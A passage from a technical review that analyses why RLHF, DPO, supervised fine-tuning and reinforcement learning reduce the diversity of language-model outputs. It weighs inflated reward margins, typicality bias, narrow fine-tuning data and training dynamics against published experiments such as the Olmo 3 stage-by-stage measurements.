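GX-Chen and colleagues analyze two cases. In the first, the responses are equally likely under the reference policy but their rewards differ slightly. In their example, a difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 produces the extreme odds mentioned earlier in favor of the higher-reward response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer that response.

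The outcome depends heavily on β. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value, but it is a tenth of the lowest value in Slocum and colleagues' range. At β = 0.01, the same margin gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, and at β = 0.1 only 2.7 to 1. β also matters in an example from Slocum and colleagues, who say that the optimal policy would nearly always pick one of two synonyms even if people barely care which. With a 51/49 preference and equal reference probabilities, the favored word would appear 98% of the time at β = 0.01 but only 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

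In the second case, the rewards are equal. This is common in training with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1 and every incorrect answer earns 0. Two correct answers therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) separately proves that if a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm with a KL penalty converges, the equally rewarded best answers keep their original proportions.

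With equal rewards, training therefore cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, though it can still raise the rare answer's absolute probability. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 45% of the time, another 5% of the time, and ten wrong answers 5% each. When training removes the wrong answers, the correct ones rise to 90% and 10%. Entropy falls from 2.01 to 0.33 nats, but the policy has lost only wrong answers. Equal rewards explain why training does not even out the probabilities of correct answers, but they do not explain a loss of variety among them. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, raises the rewards of rare good answers to even out the probabilities.

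In one of their experiments, the model lost more diversity than this theory predicts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. An inflated margin cannot be the cause, because the margin between the two rewards was zero. The analytic optimum does not explain the collapse either, unless the starting model almost never produced a 2, because it would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

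### Typicality bias

Equal usefulness does not guarantee equal rewards, because people may favor text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They use a language model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which has no effect on the optimum.) Dividing this reward by β and taking the exponential gives

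exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) · π_ref^(α/β)

The analytic optimum multiplies this by π_ref, so it is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

The second factor is the same for all equally useful responses. Among these responses, the optimal policy is the reference policy with each probability raised to a power greater than 1 and then rescaled, which shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. This is equivalent to lowering the global temperature, which applies to the probabilities of whole responses.

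Typicality bias does not count as inflation. If people really choose familiar text more often, a reward model needs to include that preference to match their log-odds. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias and that collecting more preference data does not remove it.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under a base model, then used it in a logistic regression to predict which response in the pair was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The estimates were lower, at 0.46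 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response the higher likelihood in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so its results are not evidence about human raters.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favor likely text, but some of the effect may reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. This makes little difference to whether inflated margins explain the loss of diversity, because an accurate reward would include the raters' preference whatever its cause.

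A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole response. If the reward contains the average instead, the exponent for responses of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT), which is much closer to 1 for long responses. The table applies both versions of the formula, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, to three equally useful answers of the same length with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

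| Log-probability used in the reward | Exponent | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 6.7 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% |
| Average, 2 tokens | 3.85 | 85.5%, 12.0%, 2.5% |
| Average, 20 tokens | 1.29 | 54.7%, 28.4%, 16.9% |
| Average, 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50.5%, 29.8%, 19.7% |

The measured bias could therefore greatly narrow the range of very short answers but have little effect on the balance among long answers of similar typicality. An example from Zhang and colleagues fits this pattern: when they asked for the name of a US state, direct prompting kept returning a few answers, such as California and Texas. However, any other slight preference for those states could have the same effect.

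Typicality bias can still affect long answers if they differ a lot in typicality. In the Llama estimate, a response one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. Optimizing the policy at β = 0.1 raises this factor to the tenth power, which multiplies the more typical response's odds by 33. The bias may therefore discourage unusual writing without reducing the model's output to a single answer.

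The formula also uses π_ref for both the base model used to measure typicality and the reference policy, which is usually an SFT model. If the two were treated separately, the bias would still favor text that is likely under the base model, but the result would no longer be a simple power of the reference policy.

### Trained policies keep some of their variety

Defenders of the inflation hypothesis can reply that real models are rarely as narrow as these calculations suggest. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO at β = 0.1, the same value as in the 80/20 example, and sampled 128 solutions to each mathematical problem. Only 30% to 40% of the final solutions were repeats. If training stops well short of the optimum, the size of the margins may still affect diversity.

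GX-Chen and colleagues found an even smaller loss when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. Embedding-based diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO and to 0.192 with RLOO, a similar algorithm. The average number of functionally different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and to 3.88 with RLOO. Both of these drops are within the margin of error, and EAD rose.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found a larger but still partial loss. After alignment, all answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can also be more varied than the data it should match.

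But partial loss does not show that inflated margins are responsible. The 80/20 example has only two responses, while a real prompt has very many, and a policy at the exact optimum could still give many different answers if people liked them about equally. A test like Slocum and colleagues' also counts varied wrong answers as different solutions.

Some real models come close to the extreme case. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even choice among several options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the leading option was ahead by more than 14 nats. An accurate 80/20 margin at β = 0.1 would give almost the same gap, 13.9 nats. The similarity does not show what caused the gap, but halving the margins would hardly change the output of a model with a gap that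 large.

Inflation is more likely to matter when two answers are about equally good. Suppose people split 50/50 between them and the reference policy gives both equal probability. An accurate reward preserves that balance at any β. But if the reward model mistakenly assigns a margin of 0.2, the favored answer rises to 88% at β = 0.1 and to almost 100% at β = 0.01. A small β therefore makes even slight inflation damaging for near-ties, although it makes inflation irrelevant where people clearly prefer one answer.

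The overall importance of inflation therefore depends on how many pairs are near-ties, which can't be inferred from the average disagreement rate. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset for their chat experiments, and note that much of the disagreement may be random noise. That rate would result if preferences split about 75/25 on every pair, and accurate rewards at β = 0.1 would then already eliminate the less popular answer. But it would also result if people were evenly divided on 74% of pairs and unanimous on the rest. In that case, inflated margins could cause a large loss on the evenly divided pairs, where accurate rewards would cause none.

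## The case for supervised fine-tuning data

An inflated margin between two answers can reduce diversity only if the SFT model still gives both of them. If SFT has already taught the model to give one answer nearly every time, preference training has little diversity left to remove. On this explanation, most of the diversity disappears during SFT, before preference training begins.

SFT can narrow a model's range of outputs without rating any answer as better than another. It minimizes the average of −log π(y|x) over the example responses. With unlimited data, the optimal policy produces each response as often as the examples do. Suppose a base model solves a type of equation by factoring 30% of the time, but 90% of the examples use factoring. The ideal SFT model will then factor 90% of the time. Developers often use other language models to write the examples, and a few such models may cover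 a much smaller range of answers than the pre-training text.

### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who studied Olmo 3, an open family of models with a public checkpoint for every training stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all from the same pre-training run, on 15 tasks covering summarization, code, reasoning, instruction-following, creative writing and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.6.

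The checkpoints include the base model and three groups of models trained from it. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated their 2.3 million SFT examples. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both groups then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

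The table gives the change in SBERT diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the figures cover only the final answers.

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

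These pipelines used preference pairs only at the DPO stage. Even if inflated margins caused all of the diversity loss at that stage, they would directly account for only about 6% of the total losses in Think and 35% of those in Instruct.

The Think models lost the most diversity on tasks where people have different views or beliefs. SBERT diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, and by 79% on TruthfulQA. In mathematics, diversity fell more at the SFT stage on easier problems. Think-SFT scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and kept 36% of the base model's diversity. On a geometry benchmark where it scored 50%, it kept 54% of that diversity.

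Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers are less diverse because the models write out their reasoning first. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but diversity barely changed on most tasks. The loss of diversity therefore seems to come from the models' weights rather than the format of their replies.

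### Wording, meaning and logic

The size of the loss depends on the measure. Average SBERT diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 effective answers out of 16. EAD, which counts distinct word sequences, mostly stayed level or rose. On WritingPrompts, a story-writing task, the Think line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its SBERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

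Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording around the same content. But some of the rise in EAD may have come from post-training removing repetition within each story. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that base models often produce repetitive text when they have to write a story.

On the NLI measure of diversity, the Think models' answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted each other more than they agreed, despite the large fall in SBERT diversity. The Instruct models' answers agreed more than they contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions in Think reflected a real range of views or incoherence. The claim that SFT removes most diversity therefore applies only to diversity of meaning as one sentence encoder measures it.

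### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated SBERT diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 over all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 over correct answers, half of the drop remains when wrong answers are excluded.

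The persisting share was 83.4% on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, so most of the loss on HumanEval came from removing wrong programs.

Sentence encoders may miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the programs' syntax trees. On this measure, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions had a diversity of 0.53, while correct MBPP solutions from the base and RL-Zero models had 0.89. That suggests more narrowing, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks.

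The percentages for mathematics also describe a small absolute change, because the base model's correct solutions varied little to begin with. About 8.5 of its 16 answers to a GSM8K problem were correct, and these amounted to only 1.7 effective answers. The final Think and Instruct models gave about 15 correct answers, which amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6 effective answers.

This calculation is impossible for stories or contested questions because they have no correct answers to separate out. People's preferences are also most likely to be divided on these tasks, and an inflated margin could do the most damage there.

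### Why stage losses are not causal shares

Instruct's SFT started from Think-SFT, which had already lost 62 points of diversity, so the 38-point SFT loss in the Instruct line does not measure the effect of Instruct's data on a base model. Diversity rose by 24 points during this second round of SFT, then fell by 23 during DPO and by 5 during reinforcement learning. This sequence supports Karouzos and colleagues' description of Instruct as collapsing at DPO, although the table shows a larger loss at SFT relative to the base model.

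The sequence also weakens the case for SFT data as a complete explanation. The second round of SFT restored 24 points of diversity, and DPO then removed almost exactly that amount. The final Instruct model was slightly less diverse than the final Think model. A developer who had only broadened the SFT data would have lost the gain at the next stage.

Training order also affects which stage appears responsible for the loss of diversity. Suppose SFT and DPO both teach the same answering style, and either one alone would reduce diversity to 40% of its original level. Whichever comes first will seem to cause the entire 60-point loss, and the other will seem harmless. This could explain why diversity fell so little during DPO in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after such narrow SFT, the preferred and rejected responses were both close to what the model already produced, so DPO had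 little to change.

The data was not randomly assigned to the Instruct and Think lines. Instruct's examples came from more teachers than Think's, but they also left out the reasoning traces and added function calls. Instruct's DPO data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast between the two lines.

RL-Zero is a poor test of whether training on preference rewards preserves diversity. Its developers used verifiable rewards, which give two correct answers a margin of zero, and no KL penalty, so the analytic optimum from the earlier sections does not apply. Some RL-Zero models may also have kept their diversity because they changed very little. They solved between 49% and 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories were nearly as diverse as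 the base model's, but won only about half of the comparisons with them.

Verifiable rewards, which involve no preference margin, did greatly reduce diversity in one case. On GSM8K, the reinforcement-learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues show at which training stage diversity fell, but they did not measure or vary reward margins, so their results do not test whether inflated margins caused the loss. The 23 points that Instruct lost during DPO could come from inflated margins, from accurate preferences with a small β, or from DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses, which a later section examines.

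### Studies that place the loss at DPO

Peeperkorn and colleagues studied story writing in two earlier open models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They took 53 writing prompts, each with 50 human stories, and had the models continue each story from its first 20 tokens at a temperature of 1. Diversity fell at both SFT and DPO, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect. They concluded that DPO was mainly responsible for the loss.

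Peeperkorn and colleagues based that ranking on recall and MAUVE. Recall is the share of human stories that lie close to generated stories in an embedding space. MAUVE compares the overall distributions of human and generated text, and it falls when either quality or variety declines. Both measures fell much more steeply at DPO than at SFT. But they computed both over the stories from all 53 prompts together, so neither measure directly captures per-prompt diversity. The 50 different openings also add some variety that the models did not create.

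Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, reached the opposite ranking with the same OLMo 2 7B checkpoints. They sampled ten responses per prompt and ran them in sequence through a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B. If the responses resemble each other, the last one is easy to predict from the other nine. Their score is the remaining surprise per byte, multiplied by a coherence term that gives random text a low score.

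| Stage | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RL | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total drop in diversity on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench. Khoriaty and colleagues report that the further drop at DPO is statistically significant on both sets of prompts. Their table lists a corrected p-value of 1.0 for the DPO drop on AlpacaEval, but this is probably an error, because the drop was large and fairly consistent across 150 prompts.

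Their measure has its own bias because it also depends on how predictable each response is by itself. SFT teaches a model to write in a regular assistant style, so some of the SFT drop could reflect more predictable prose rather than more similar answers. But Khoriaty and colleagues also found a loss of diversity when they measured the same responses with EAD and SBERT.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO, based on tests of Zephyr, a model descended from Mistral-7B. He sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped them by the two-word sequences they shared. All ten answers fell into one group for 0.0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The differences are statistically clear but small, since even after DPO the model gave at least two kinds of answer to 96% of the questions.

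Token entropy gives Liu somewhat stronger evidence. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so 70% of the decline occurred during DPO. But as the earlier examples showed, token entropy can change without a matching change in meaning.

Liu repeated the test on Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. After DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, all ten answers fell into one group for only 0.5% of the questions. Liu concludes that how much diversity a model loses depends on its training recipe.

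Karouzos and colleagues also cite O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), who found that the loss of diversity in creative tasks occurred at the reward step.

### Whether the breadth of SFT data explains the disagreement

Karouzos and colleagues propose that narrow SFT data cause a steep loss of diversity during SFT, while broader data leave more diversity for DPO to remove. The results for the two Olmo 3 lines fit this explanation. It cannot explain why Peeperkorn and colleagues disagree with Khoriaty and colleagues about OLMo 2, because both groups tested the same checkpoints, trained on the same SFT data. The difference must come from the tasks, the prompts, the sampling or the measures.

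In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models of two sizes each. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and many answers read like paraphrases of each other. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the similarity only slightly.

Liu found almost no loss of diversity in a Tulu 3 model, while Fortier and colleagues found its answers strikingly similar. The two results are compatible because Liu's test counts a loss only if all ten answers to a factual question share enough wording, so it can miss answers that paraphrase one another. Both studies suggest that DPO had little effect on Tulu 3's diversity.

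Fortier and colleagues left base models out of this comparison because base models need different prompts. Their figures show that SFT models give similar answers, but not how much of that similarity came from SFT.

It therefore remains plausible that the breadth of the fine-tuning data is one of several causes. A direct test would train copies of the same base model on answers to the same prompts from one, two or ten teachers, then give each copy the same preference training. Karouzos and colleagues call for experiments that vary the data directly.

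### What SFT can add to a base model

Fortier and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this type. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors for each topic. On four of the five topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as time as a river. The fine-tuning metaphors contained none of these images, so the preference must have come from pre-training.

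Fortier and colleagues next added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then generated. When it used the sixth most common image, the rate was only 1% to 12%. Metaphors with improbable food images, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect. They conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify a model's existing preferences but not introduce new ones.

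The last part of that conclusion is too strong. When they repeated the food metaphor for time, five to seven copies in a training set of nearly a thousand examples were enough for the model to learn it. Real SFT datasets contain millions of examples, and a model can evidently learn to repeat a pattern that appears in thousands of them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an investigation by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

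Fortier and colleagues also found that base models converged on favorite answers when the prompt led them to behave like an assistant. Part of the measured drop in diversity between a base model and its SFT version may therefore come from the switch to the assistant role. The base model continues the prompt, possibly as a forum post or a list of questions, and some of its "diversity" consists of such continuations.

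### SFT can also increase diversity

If SFT narrowed models by its nature, more SFT would make them narrower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by comparing a model's variety with that of the people it should imitate. The measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(q) = Σ q(a)²

Here q(a) is the probability of answer a. The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by the target population's:

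R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the target. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. For example, if people split 50/50 on a question, two of them agree half the time. If a model splits 80/20, two of its answers match 68% of the time, so its ratio is 0.68/0.5, or 1.36.

The paper also derives the expected ratio for a model trained on a limited sample. Let p(a) be the target probability of answer a, and let b(a) be the average error in the model's probability for it over many training runs. Then

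average R = 1 + [ variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) · b(a) ] / C(target)

The variance is the total variance of the model's probabilities between runs. Like the squared errors, it can only increase the ratio. Suppose the target is 80/20, and half of the training runs produce a 100/0 model and the other half a 60/40 model. The probabilities averaged over runs match the target exactly, but the average collision probability is 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the target, a ratio of 1.12.

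The last term can be positive or negative. If every run instead produces a 50/50 model, the squared errors add 0.18 to the collision probability but the last term subtracts 0.36, so the ratio falls to 0.74. Whether a small dataset leaves a model too narrow or too varied therefore depends on where the model started and what it has to learn.

The researchers tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the target came from the people in that group who had answered it. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, meaning their answers varied much less than people's answers. A small amount of fine-tuning data made the fourth model worse, raising its median ratio on the US General Social Survey to 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, however, all four models were within 10%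 of the human level on all three surveys.

A second experiment used programs that people had written for coding problems. It measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and two models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did. More fine-tuning moved all four medians closer to 1, raising diversity in some models and lowering it in others.

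These results are good evidence that SFT does not inherently narrow a model. Its effect depends on how varied the examples are and how well the model learns them. This supports the view that the teachers explain the Olmo 3 results, since a model that learns to imitate two teachers will be about as narrow as they are.

All four models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments show only that SFT can make a model with narrow output more diverse, not how SFT initially affects a base model. The survey answers were also single choices from a list. The paper proves that the gap between the target's and the model's collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. But an error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, which raises the bound to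 1.41. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem doesn't limit it for long answers with errors of that size.

### Narrowing through imitation of other models

A model that learns from sampled answers can end up with a narrower range of answers than its teacher. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied this in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model, shown one of its own correct answers as a demonstration. Their method uses no learned reward, only a program that checks which answers are correct.

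They derived the policy that best matches such teachers under a KL penalty with coefficient β. It is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( average of log[ π₀(y|x, d) / π₀(y|x) ] / (1 + β) )

Here π₀ is the starting model and the average is over demonstrations d. The log-ratio is positive if seeing the demonstration makes response y more likely. It takes the place of the reward in the analytic optimum, but it can differ between two equally correct answers.

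Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. Demonstrations drawn from its correct answers will show A three times as often as B. Suppose a demonstration of A changes the probabilities of A and B to 90% and 5%, while a demonstration of B changes them to 30% and 60%. With no KL penalty, the best policy raises the ratio of A to B from 3 to about 7.3. A verifiable reward would have left the ratio at 3, because both answers are correct.

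Nicolicioiu and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded groups of them. Self-distillation converged to whichever group the starting model slightly favored, at every KL strength they tried. GRPO kept both groups whenever it had a KL penalty. In the graph task described earlier, self-distillation also produced the smallest range of routes. These experiments show that a model can lose diversity without any preference margins, but ordinary SFT uses a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't have the same feedback loop.

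Inflated margins could also reduce diversity indirectly, through imitation. The GPT models that supplied some of Instruct's SFT examples had already been through preference training. If inflated margins made those models' outputs less diverse, Instruct would have learned the same limited range from their examples, and a comparison of training stages would attribute the loss to SFT. The 6% and 35% shares above cover only the direct effect of margins in Olmo 3's own preference training. To measure the indirect effect, researchers would have to collect SFT examples from a teacher model before and after its preference training, then train the same base model on each set.

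## The case for reinforcement-learning dynamics that miss the analytic optimum

Both reward-based explanations assume that training gets close to the analytic optimum. But a real run takes a limited number of steps, learns only from answers the current policy samples, and approximates the KL penalty. On this rival view, the path of training determines how much diversity remains, so two runs with the same rewards and the same β can differ in diversity.

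The earlier calculations could then be wrong in either direction. A run that stops early keeps more variety than the formula predicts, which could explain why some models trained at a small β stayed fairly varied. Training can also drift away from the optimum and leave less variety than predicted. That may have happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for outputting 1 or 2 and it settled on one number.

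### Margins matter most before training converges

Natural policy gradient, a simplified training algorithm, shows how much the stopping point matters. At each step it multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of the learning rate times the gradient of the objective, then rescales. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, use it as one of two models of GRPO training. With a KL penalty and very small steps, the log-probability ratio L of two responses changes at the rate

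dL/dt = m − β · (L − L_ref)

Here m is the reward margin, L_ref is the log-ratio under the reference policy, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The reward pushes L at a constant speed, while the penalty pulls it back harder the further it moves. If training starts from the reference policy, the solution is

L(t) = L_ref + (m/β) · (1 − exp(−βt))

For large t, this is the analytic optimum. But while βt is small, L is close to L_ref + m · t, and β has little effect. The table uses the formula to give the probability of the preferred response when two responses start out equally likely and the preference between them is 80/20.

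| t | Accurate margin, β = 0.1 | Doubled margin, β = 0.1 | Doubled margin, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.3% | 79.4% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Limit | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

This gives defenders of the inflation hypothesis a good reply to the argument from small β. Doubling the margin makes no practical difference at the optimum, but at t = 1 it cuts the less popular answer from 21% of samples to 7%. Inflated margins could therefore reduce diversity by speeding up training, even if they barely change the policy that training would eventually reach.

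The choice of optimizer weakens this reply. Developers typically use AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. Doubling every reward doubles the reward gradient, but AdamW cancels most of that change while the KL penalty's gradient is still small. Uneven inflation would still have an effect, because prompts with inflated margins would contribute a larger share of each update.

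### Why frequent answers gain on equally good ones

Training can also narrow a policy when the margin between two answers is zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies a policy that picks one outcome from a fixed list. Each outcome i has an adjustable number z_i and is picked with probability p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Training maximizes the expected return, Σ_k p_k r_k, where r_k is the reward for outcome k.

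Raising z_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The derivative of the average reward with respect to z_i is therefore

p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i

where a_i, the advantage, is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Gradient flow, which is gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, changes each z_i at exactly this rate. The log-ratio of two outcomes then follows

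d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage a, so the log-ratio of their probabilities, p_i and p_j, changes at the rate (p_i − p_j) · a. When a is positive, the ratio shifts further toward the more frequent outcome, because the policy samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. Exponential growth would require a steady push, though, and the advantage shrinks as worse outcomes disappear. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 40%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The advantage of a correct answer is then equal to the probability of the wrong one. Solving the equations gives this path:

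| Training time | A | B | Wrong answer | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 6 | 66% | 22% | 12% | 3 |
| 32 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 6 |
| 117 | 91% | 8% | 0.5% | 11 |

The ratio ends up growing roughly with the square root of training time. If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate of 0.08 per unit of time, the ratio would have passed 20,000 by the last row. A still crowds out B eventually, but a training run of ordinary length might end long before that.

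The theorem also covers less than its authors claim. They write that the equation holds with KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. It replaces each advantage a_i with

a_i − β · ( log(p_i/π_ref,i) − KL )

where KL is the policy's current divergence from the reference. At the analytic optimum all these adjusted advantages are zero, so the flow stops there. If A has pulled too far ahead of B, its adjusted advantage is lower than B's, which works against the feedback. The drift toward A is then temporary, although with a small β the recovery could take longer than the run.

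The result depends on the training algorithm, although the paper's abstract claims otherwise. Under natural policy gradient without a penalty, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate r_i − r_j, the difference in their rewards, so equally good answers keep their original ratio. Training large language models with AdamW doesn't exactly match either this idealized case or the paper's.

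Sinha and colleagues showed the feedback in a small grid world. Two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. A policy that spread its probability evenly over these paths would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached it nearly 100% of the time, although it had reached both endpoints early in training.

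They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers. Every valid answer earned a reward of 1. They compared GRPO with a modified version that divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the sampled group, which cancels the advantage of common answers. The table gives the share of all valid answers that the trained models found.

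| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and inflated margins cannot explain GRPO's low coverage because valid answers had equal rewards. But the results do not show that GRPO missed its optimum. The comparison omits the starting model, which may already have favored a few answers, and the analytic optimum would have preserved that imbalance. Inverse scaling also changes the target by making each outcome's ideal probability proportional to its reward. That target has no clear meaning for Bradley-Terry rewards, which can be negative and have no fixed zero.

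### Random drift among correct answers

Gradient flow uses exact averages, while real training estimates them from random samples. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, show that sampling noise alone can reduce diversity. They analyze a basic policy-gradient algorithm with a reward of 1 for a valid path through a graph and 0 for an invalid one. Once the policy proposes only valid next steps, its expected KL divergence from the uniform distribution over those steps never decreases.

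A policy that drifts toward one of two correct answers tends to stay there for a while. When both answers have a probability of 50%, each sample moves the log-ratio of their probabilities by the learning rate η, up or down with equal probability. At 90/10, sampling the common answer raises the log-ratio by 0.2η and sampling the rare one lowers it by 1.8η. The average change is zero in both cases, but the typical change is smaller at 90/10, so the policy tends to move away more slowly.

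Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on a graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there while the number of different correct paths kept falling, until the model produced only one path for each pair of start and end points. With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths but was less accurate on the training pairs.

This is a clear case of diversity loss without any margin between correct answers, but GRPO would limit this kind of drift. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is zero and the reward term produces no update. The size of the effect in large models is also uncertain. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models had no KL penalty either, yet they lost only 7% of their diversity.

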